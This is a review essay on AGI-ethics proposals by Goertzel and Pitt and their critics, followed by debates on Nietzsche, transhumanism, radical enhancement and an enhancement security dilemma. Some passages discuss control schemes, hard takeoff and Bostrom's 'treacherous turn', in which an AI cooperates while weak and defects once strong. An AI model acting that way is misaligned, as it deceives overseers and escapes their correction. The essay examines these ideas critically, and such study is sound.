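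Goertzel and Pitt now prefer the name Coherent Blended Volition (CBV), because "aggregated" suggested an average. A blend combines the essential parts of divergent views into something new, and each party has to agree that it includes enough of their own view. People would work out the blend through discussion, whereas CEV would use a specialised program to work out the result.

Goertzel and Pitt object that programmers could implement CEV in many ways, with no rigorous method of choosing between them, and that human wishes might never converge. Both objections are fair. But CBV also needs people to converge, through negotiation, before the first powerful AGI arrives. Goertzel and Pitt suggest that an AGI could moderate the discussions. That might make a global discussion feasible, but it would also let the AGI influence the values that are supposed to guide such systems.

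### A community of AGIs

The seventh proposal, from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is to create a community of many AGIs with similar ethics and roughly equal power, so that if one starts to misbehave, the others can correct it. This works better if they can read each other's minds. Goertzel and Pitt planned a mechanism called Psynese to translate one OpenCog system's thoughts into another's terms, but had not yet built it. They compare the community to BitTorrent and Bitcoin, networks that keep working as long as most members follow the rules.

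They concede that a community does not protect against a "hard takeoff", in which one member suddenly becomes far more intelligent while its ethics change. They hope that the others would still control enough resources to respond in time. This depends on the speed of the takeoff, so the seventh proposal works only if something else, such as the fourth, has already kept self-improvement slow.

The comparison with Bitcoin has the same limit, since it assumes that no member can gain most of the network's computing power. AGIs with similar designs and training would also understand each other more easily but tend to have the same faults. Even without a takeoff, a community would be much less able to correct a fault shared by all its members than a fault in just one of them.

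### The AGI Nanny

Under the eighth proposal, AGI would advance slowly enough for researchers to revise their ethical theories at each stage. One way to enforce this would be an "AGI Nanny", a system at least as intelligent as humans, with the power to police the world but no inclination to change itself radically. It would prevent anyone from building more advanced AGI, or other technologies that could trigger the singularity, until people understood how to build them with acceptable safety, and would then give up control.

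In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) had already sketched such a system. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a great many robots. Its goals would include handing over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary, and avoiding anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

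Goertzel's contribution to the symposium on Chalmers, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), connects the idea with Chalmers's view that a choice not to continue is what would most likely prevent a singularity. Goertzel describes a plausible way for that to happen, in which people might build a Nanny to protect themselves from AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and it could delay the singularity or prevent it forever. Chalmers's premises could then all be true without superintelligence arriving, because he qualified them with "absent defeaters".

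The main technical objection, raised by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon and summarised in the LessWrong entry *Nanny AI*, is that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. In his 2011 essay, Goertzel rejects the related claim that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI, because the Nanny would not have to keep its goals through radical self-modification, which he considers the hardest part. He has a point, but people would still have to specify its goals correctly. A machine that must predict what an informed majority would oppose already has to do much of what CEV requires.

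The political difficulty is at least as great. Goertzel accepts that a Nanny would require either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party acting without permission. He expects cooperation to become easier once leaders see the risks. But in their joint paper, he and Pitt argue that a dramatic advance would make a ban harder because leaders would see the benefits. Both reactions are possible, but he needs a reason to expect leaders to focus on the risks when considering a Nanny and on the benefits when considering a ban.

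### Does starting sooner slow AGI down?

The ninth proposal seems to contradict the eighth. Goertzel and Pitt argue that because computers and programming tools keep improving, the same ideas will produce AGI more slowly if work starts now than if it starts in ten years. An early start would therefore leave more time to develop ethical theory alongside AGI.

A made-up example shows what is right about this. Suppose AGI needs 20 years of work with today's tools, and tools double in speed every two years. A team that starts today finishes in about six years. A team that starts ten years from now needs only about seven months, but finishes roughly four and a half years after the first team. Starting early makes development more gradual but also makes AGI arrive sooner. That is safer if ethical theorists mainly need working systems to study, as Goertzel and Pitt believe, but riskier if they mainly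 need time.

The figures are also based on effort staying constant. Goertzel and Pitt expect exciting results to attract more money to AGI and then to its ethics. If the money for AGI comes first, an early start could cause the race they want to avoid.

### Reception and later papers

Someone shared the paper on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky's followers used, and called its case against regulation "pretty convincing". The poster also doubted that the proposals would work if there were a hard takeoff or a "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that the first AGI could use at once. One reader added that governments had tried to restrict cryptography and given up. Another found the ninth proposal "a little shaky" and noted that Goertzel would benefit if people followed it.

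*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the proposals made by then and cited Goertzel and Pitt's paper. Its own list of promising approaches is quite different. It includes regulation and confining AGI for the medium term, and human-like architectures for the long term. Goertzel and Pitt had doubted regulation, preferred the opposite of confinement, and rejected human-like goal systems.

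John Gray Cox argues in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (2015) that the usual ethical theories are unsuitable for teaching to AGI because they let one party work out the right answer alone. He would teach AGI to negotiate, and would replace the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule": treat others as *they* would have you treat them. He gives the example of a class in which the philosopher Michael Sandel asked whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to save four who need organs. One student proposed taking organs from one of the four, who was dying anyway, to save the other three. Sandel said this spoiled the example, but Cox thinks it is the kind of creative answer an AGI should look for.

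Cox's rule is good advice for a powerful being that already cares what others want, but it gives an indifferent one no reason to follow it. Cox himself mentions the Athenians, who simply told the weaker Melians to submit. He also warns that negotiators can agree on something that harms people who are not present. The same warning applies to CBV, because it doesn't consult the Martians.

Cox's draft law is more practical. It would require anyone seeking US federal money for AI research to predict the work's effect on friendly and wise AI, and to report afterwards whether the prediction was right. At least 1% of the research funds would go to the ethics of AI. The law would cover all federally funded AI research, so it would avoid Goertzel and Pitt's main objection to an early ban, that someone would have to distinguish AGI from narrow AI.

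Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, reviews Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name and again defends open development. He objects to Bostrom's suggestion that a small, isolated team might build superintelligence under international control, and expects open projects to produce several AGIs that balance one another. His strongest criticism is that Bostrom shows disaster is possible but then writes as if it were likely. Designers build and teach a mind rather than picking one at random from all possible minds. But this doesn't show that disaster is unlikely, and Goertzel admits that his own optimism is an intuition.

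The review also weakens the third proposal. Goertzel now agrees with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AGI free to modify itself will probably abandon its original goals. He describes those goals as scaffolding for the early stages and hopes that a cooperative system will develop well without them. If he is right, a stable goal hierarchy might still help to raise a young AGI, but it would offer little protection against a mature one.

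Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, recommends Goertzel and Pitt for "constructive suggestions" and is more confident than they are. He compares controlling a superintelligence to building a better car battery. Nobody can do either yet, but he thinks progress in the field should provide the answer. He expects the first AIs that act on their own to be clumsy enough that people will notice and correct harmful behaviour, and later ones to keep each other in check.

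Gradual progress gives people more chances to fix mistakes, but only mistakes they can see. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", which Goertzel discusses and Agar does not, an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Agar's confidence is also surprising after his paper on uploading, in which he treated a 20% chance of death as a reason to refuse. He could reply that the risk from AI is much smaller and the benefits much larger, but he gives no estimate of the risk.

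### Open models and regulation today

Open development now often means releasing a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Outsiders can then run and alter the model but usually can't help make it, so releasing weights risks malicious copies without bringing all the benefits that Goertzel and Pitt wanted. Governments have begun to regulate AI without banning AGI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power, under the EU's AI Act, to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use these powers without deciding whether a model is AGI.

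## Human enhancement and the posthuman

Nearly half the items in the three issues are about what people might turn themselves into. Their authors disagree about what a posthuman would be and whether anyone should want to become one.

### The overhuman and the posthuman

The Nietzsche exchange began with a remark by Bostrom. In his history of transhumanism he wrote that the movement had only "surface-level similarities" with Nietzsche's vision, and probably had at least as much in common with the liberal utilitarian John Stuart Mill. His reason was that transhumanists care about individual liberty and the welfare of everyone. Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, answered that the similarities are fundamental. ("Overhuman" is his translation of *Übermensch*, which in German applies to both sexes.)

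Sorgner's main premise is that Nietzsche and the transhumanists both see humanity as unfinished. Neither believes in a fixed human nature or in eternal values, and both admire science and people who keep working on themselves. As Sorgner reads Nietzsche, "higher humans" such as Goethe develop their gifts as far as the species allows but can't pass them on to their children. Once there are enough higher humans, and some other conditions that Nietzsche left vague are met, several couples will give birth to members of a new species, the overhumans.

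This is close to the scheme of the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, in which transhumans link present people to a posthuman species, but not to Bostrom's. Bostrom thinks a living person might acquire posthuman capacities through technology and remain the same person, perhaps even human. Sorgner accepts this difference, so he disagrees with Bostrom less than it first appears.

Sorgner also complained that transhumanists had not explained why anyone should want posthumans. Nietzsche's overhuman replaces the Christian afterlife as the thing that gives life meaning. Sorgner suspected that giving life meaning is also the only ultimate justification for the posthuman, and that this justification can persuade only people who find it meaningful to be a posthuman's ancestor.

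Sorgner had not claimed that transhumanists knowingly drew on Nietzsche, as Blackford (2010) notes in *Nietzsche and European Posthumanisms*. But More (2010) says in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman* that he himself did, in the 1990 essay that set out transhumanism as a philosophy. He thinks transhumanists may take what they like from Nietzsche and leave the rest, and he leaves out eternal recurrence, the idea that everything will happen again exactly as before. He then contrasts utilitarian transhumanists, who have a duty to help everyone rise, with Nietzschean ones, who have no such duty but may help out of an overflow of personal strength. He thinks neither kind can claim to be the true version of transhumanism.

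Hauskeller (2010), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, sided with Bostrom. He took transhumanism to be a moral project, since its supporters want people to have longer, healthier and happier lives, and Nietzsche despised such projects. Nietzsche's example of "a kind of overhuman" was Cesare Borgia, whom he admired as a human predator. Nietzsche also thought that most people did not deserve immortality, and that the overhuman knows himself to be nothing but body, which is hard to reconcile with hopes of mind uploading. Hauskeller read the overhuman as a rare individual, rather than a future species, who is strong enough to accept reality with all its suffering and to want it all again. On this reading, the overhuman has no reason to improve the human condition.

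More and Hauskeller agree that eternal recurrence is incompatible with transhumanism, but they differ over whether anything recognisably Nietzschean is left without recurrence. Hauskeller calls it the true centre of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the book in which the overhuman appears.

Hibbard (2010), in *Nietzsche's Overhuman Is an Ideal Whereas Posthumans Will Be Real*, takes the overhuman to be an unreachable ideal limit of human progress, citing Nietzsche's remark about an "infinite distance" between humans and overhumans. He expects posthumans to be actual beings, the next stages of that progress. An unreachable ideal may inspire people, but it needs no laws. Real posthumans would live alongside people who were not posthuman, and the two groups would have to settle what they owed each other. Hibbard therefore suggests that Thomas Hobbes, with his social contract, is a more useful forerunner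 than Nietzsche for transhumanists who worry about radical inequality.

Hobbes is an awkward choice for that purpose. He thought people had reason to accept a contract because they are roughly equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest by cunning or with help. Posthumans might have nothing to fear from ordinary people, in which case his argument would give them no reason to accept one.

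Sorgner (2010), in *Beyond Humanism*, replies to all three. He takes "infinite distance" as a metaphor because he finds nothing in Nietzsche that makes overhumans impossible. Against Hauskeller, he points out that Nietzsche calls humanity the link between animals and overhumans, and that the notebooks contain attempts at a theory of evolution. In response to More, he argues that the overhuman and eternal recurrence are logically separable. He adds that most transhumanists want longer lives rather than literal immortality.

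Sorgner is less convincing on technology. Nietzsche wanted education to bring about the overhuman, and Sorgner argues that genetic enhancement by parents is like education and that Nietzsche would therefore probably have approved of it too. But Sorgner also says that higher humans become what they are partly by working hard on themselves, and children do no work to get the genes their parents choose.

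Sorgner concedes that he finds Nietzsche's political vision unattractive, because it leads to a society in which most people work so that a few can create culture. He warns that an overly libertarian transhumanism could lead to a similar society, with the genetically enhanced at the top.

Scholars have kept arguing about Nietzsche's relation to transhumanism. In *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, Knoll agrees with Sorgner that human enhancement is central to Nietzsche's thought, but denies that the overhuman is a new species. The historian Elise Bohan, who wrote a doctoral thesis on transhumanism, thinks the two sides can be reconciled and that the controversy is mostly "much ado about nothing". Bohan seems right about More and Hauskeller, because More's testimony is good evidence that Nietzsche influenced transhumanism, and Hauskeller's quotations are good evidence that Nietzsche would have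 disliked the result.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Becoming posthuman might be bad, whatever ideal the posthuman represents. In *Thoughts about our species' future*, Agar (2010) summarised some of the main arguments of his book *Humanity's End* for a journal whose readers included some of the most committed supporters of radical enhancement. He does not oppose all enhancement, and considers genes that gave someone the ability of today's elite athletes, for example, only a moderate change. Agar's wager against uploading also comes from *Humanity's End*.

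Bronstein (2010) describes the book's argument in her *Book review*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Radical enhancement would probably turn the people who undergo it into a different species.
2. Much of what humans rightly value, including their art, their relationships and even morality, is valuable from the standpoint of their own species and may be worth little to another.
3. Nobody has evidence that posthumans would keep these values.
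4. When an action's outcome is unknown and possibly bad, people should assume the worst until its defenders show that they can avoid it.
5. People should therefore reject radical enhancement.

The first premise depends on what a species is. Agar defines one as a group whose members can normally reproduce with each other and want to. Bronstein objects that this definition may become obsolete if most reproduction takes place in a petri dish. She suggests defining a species as a group engaged in a common act of *social* reproduction, which would save Agar's argument. But on either definition, some radical enhancements would leave people human. Someone who stayed healthy to 500 could still marry an ordinary person and bring up ordinary children. Agar's argument applies best to changes that would cut people off from each other, such as a vast increase in intelligence.

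Bostrom expects posthumans to go on enjoying quantum physics and chess. Agar doubts it, and Bronstein agrees with Agar, remarking that few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimps do. Her comparison supports the second and third premises, but it also shows their limits, because people don't miss grooming each other for lice. If values are relative to species, posthumans would have their own pleasures and wouldn't miss human ones, so only someone who had not yet changed would see the loss.

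Agar can reply, as he did about uploading, that people have to decide by the values they have now. This is a good argument for refusing enhancement, but a weaker one for stopping other people, who may care less about what they would lose.

The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise. The philosopher David Roden, who had an article in the Nietzsche issue, rejects precaution of this kind. Roden (2011) argues that nobody can evaluate posthuman life without becoming posthuman or being present when posthumans emerge. He concludes that it is in our interest to create them, and better still to become them, because we might then have some say in what posthuman life is like. He thinks precaution makes sense only when people know the worst case, which they cannot know here.

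Agar and Roden draw opposite conclusions from the same ignorance. Roden is right that refusing also means deciding without knowing. But people can recognise some terrible outcomes, such as the extinction of everyone who stayed human, without understanding posthuman minds. His experiment might also be impossible to undo, and it would not settle the matter for Agar, because anyone who became posthuman to find out would judge the result by posthuman values.

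*Humanity's End* also makes an argument about the people left behind. Agar fears that posthumans would relate to humans roughly as humans relate to chimps. For example, people with many more years to lose would have good reasons to test their medicines on unmodified humans. James Hughes hopes that humans, chimps and posthumans will share common rights as persons. Agar answers that chimps have no such rights today, and that even campaigners for animals put humans first in hard cases. Bronstein adds that the world's poorest people, who often can't get treatment for malaria, would have no access to enhancement and so no choice about whether to use it. The argument about those left behind is the stronger of the two, because it holds even if posthumans have wonderful lives.

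### What enhancement would do to vulnerability

Many people want enhancement because they want to be safer from disease, ageing and death. In *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, Coeckelbergh (2011) argues that enhancement would only change the ways people can be hurt, without making anyone invulnerable. Antibiotics led to resistant bacteria, and the risks of tiny robots in the bloodstream are unknown. An uploaded mind would still depend on hardware, which can break, and on information, which can disintegrate. Posthumans who knew they could die would suffer from that knowledge, unless they gave up self-awareness.

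People who care about anything outside themselves risk losing it. Coeckelbergh thinks posthumans could escape this risk only by becoming perfect Stoics who valued nothing external, and he doubts that such beings would deserve the name "posthuman". His example is the clones in Michel Houellebecq's novel *The Possibility of an Island*, who live alone in fenced compounds and feel less sadness than humans, but also less desire and joy.

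Coeckelbergh easily shows that invulnerability is impossible. His claim that even attempts to reduce our overall vulnerability are bound to fail is much more doubtful. He argues that for every disease medicine conquers, at least one new disease escapes control. But the number of diseases matters less than how much harm they do, and life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, despite resistant bacteria.

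The argument about caring is better, because in that case the gain itself brings a loss. A drug that made grief impossible would probably weaken love as well. Some vulnerabilities would even grow, since someone with a thousand healthy years ahead loses more in a fatal accident. Coeckelbergh's practical conclusion, that people should ask which vulnerabilities they want instead of imagining they could have none, is modest and sensible.

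### Choosing for children

Adults who enhance themselves at least choose the risk. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to parents choosing their children's genes. He thinks the children would feel pushed in a direction someone else had picked, more than if their genes had been left to chance. He also thinks a child can resist an upbringing and later undo its effects, but can't undo a genome.

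Bostrom replies that "genetic roulette" has no special merit. Most parents want what is good for their children, so their choices will usually be better than chance. Sorgner disputes the view that the effects of genes are permanent while those of upbringing are reversible. He discusses a deaf couple who chose a deaf sperm donor to have a deaf child. Such a child might later get an implant and hear, so the effects of genes are not always permanent. Upbringing can also have permanent effects. Aristotle held that a settled character trait is almost impossible to lose, childhood trauma can damage someone for life, and few people could forget their mother tongue if they tried. Since parents have a duty to educate their children, Sorgner concludes that they may sometimes have a duty to enhance them.

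He shows that Habermas drew the line in the wrong place, but some of his examples are weak. Trauma is not a form of education, and his case of an adult who reverses an inherited eye colour by silencing a gene is hypothetical. He also leaves part of Habermas's complaint unanswered, because a child can argue with a teacher during the teaching but not with a decision made before the child was conceived.

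Matthew Lucas's *Baby Steps to Superintelligence* (2012) is about children and neuroprosthetics, devices that connect to the nervous system. The most familiar is the cochlear implant, which lets many deaf people hear. Surgeons often fit it in very young children, because the brain learns to make sense of sound most easily in the first few years. If implants that raised intelligence also worked best when fitted early, parents who waited for their child's consent would give up much of the benefit.

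That is the best reason for implanting early, but it also leads to the strongest objection. A surgeon could later remove the device but could not undo the years a brain had spent growing up relying on it. The child would also depend for life on whoever maintained and updated it. With a cochlear implant, parents accept these drawbacks to give a child an ability that most people have and that is needed for much of ordinary life. There is no comparable need for an ability that nobody has yet, unless other parents start buying it for their children.

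### The transhuman security dilemma

*The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (McIntosh 2010) discusses that sort of competition. A security dilemma arises when one state arms in self-defense, and other states see this as a threat and arm in response. The first state then arms further, and all of them may end up less safe even if none wanted a conflict. The dilemma is worse when states can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, or when they believe a small lead could be decisive.

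McIntosh, a political scientist, applies this to enhancement through genetics, nanotechnology, computing and brain science. A state that doesn't know what its rivals are doing to their soldiers has reason to assume the worst and try to keep up. He describes an American military research programme that aimed to keep soldiers thinking clearly for at least 96 hours without sleep, and potentially for more than 168. He also imagines armies suppressing their soldiers' inhibition against killing, and asks what would happen when they came home.

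Firms and families would feel similar pressures. If a government guaranteed every child some basic enhancement, richer parents would buy more, and voters would demand a higher minimum. McIntosh expects regulation to fail for much the same reasons Goertzel and Pitt gave against a ban on AGI. A 2004 survey of stem cell rules in thirty countries found no two alike, and he expects some countries to become havens for enhancement, as others are for tax. Banning enhancement within a country would drive the trade underground, as banning drugs did. He thinks the world can at best manage the spread of these technologies and endure it.

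McIntosh also considers a more hopeful view from the science writer Ronald Bailey, who argues that liberal societies already give equal rights to people of very unequal abilities and could do the same for posthumans. McIntosh replies that this might work within a liberal society, but that the world as a whole is not one.

McIntosh's answer is fair, but he moves too quickly from a security dilemma to an unstoppable race. Suppose a state's outcome is worth 4 if neither it nor its rival enhances its soldiers, 2 if both do, and 0 if only the rival does. If enhancing alone is worth 5, the state should enhance its soldiers no matter what it expects its rival to do. But if enhancing alone is worth only 3, because the programme is expensive and dangerous, the state does better to hold back whenever it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. Inspections and treaties could then help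 by raising that confidence. McIntosh writes as if the first case were the only one, remarking that "in a world of sheep, the wolves rule". Yet he also describes how the nuclear powers learned to live with deterrence and slowed the spread of their weapons.

The kind of enhancement matters too. An army could give its soldiers a wakefulness drug within days, and its rivals might never know. Disease resistance poses little threat to anyone. Genetic changes to embryos would take about eighteen years to produce a recruit, which gives rivals time to notice and respond. McIntosh cited experts who predicted in 2004 that nobody would try such changes in humans for at least fifteen years. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, whom a Chinese court later sent to prison, announced the first known case, the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited.
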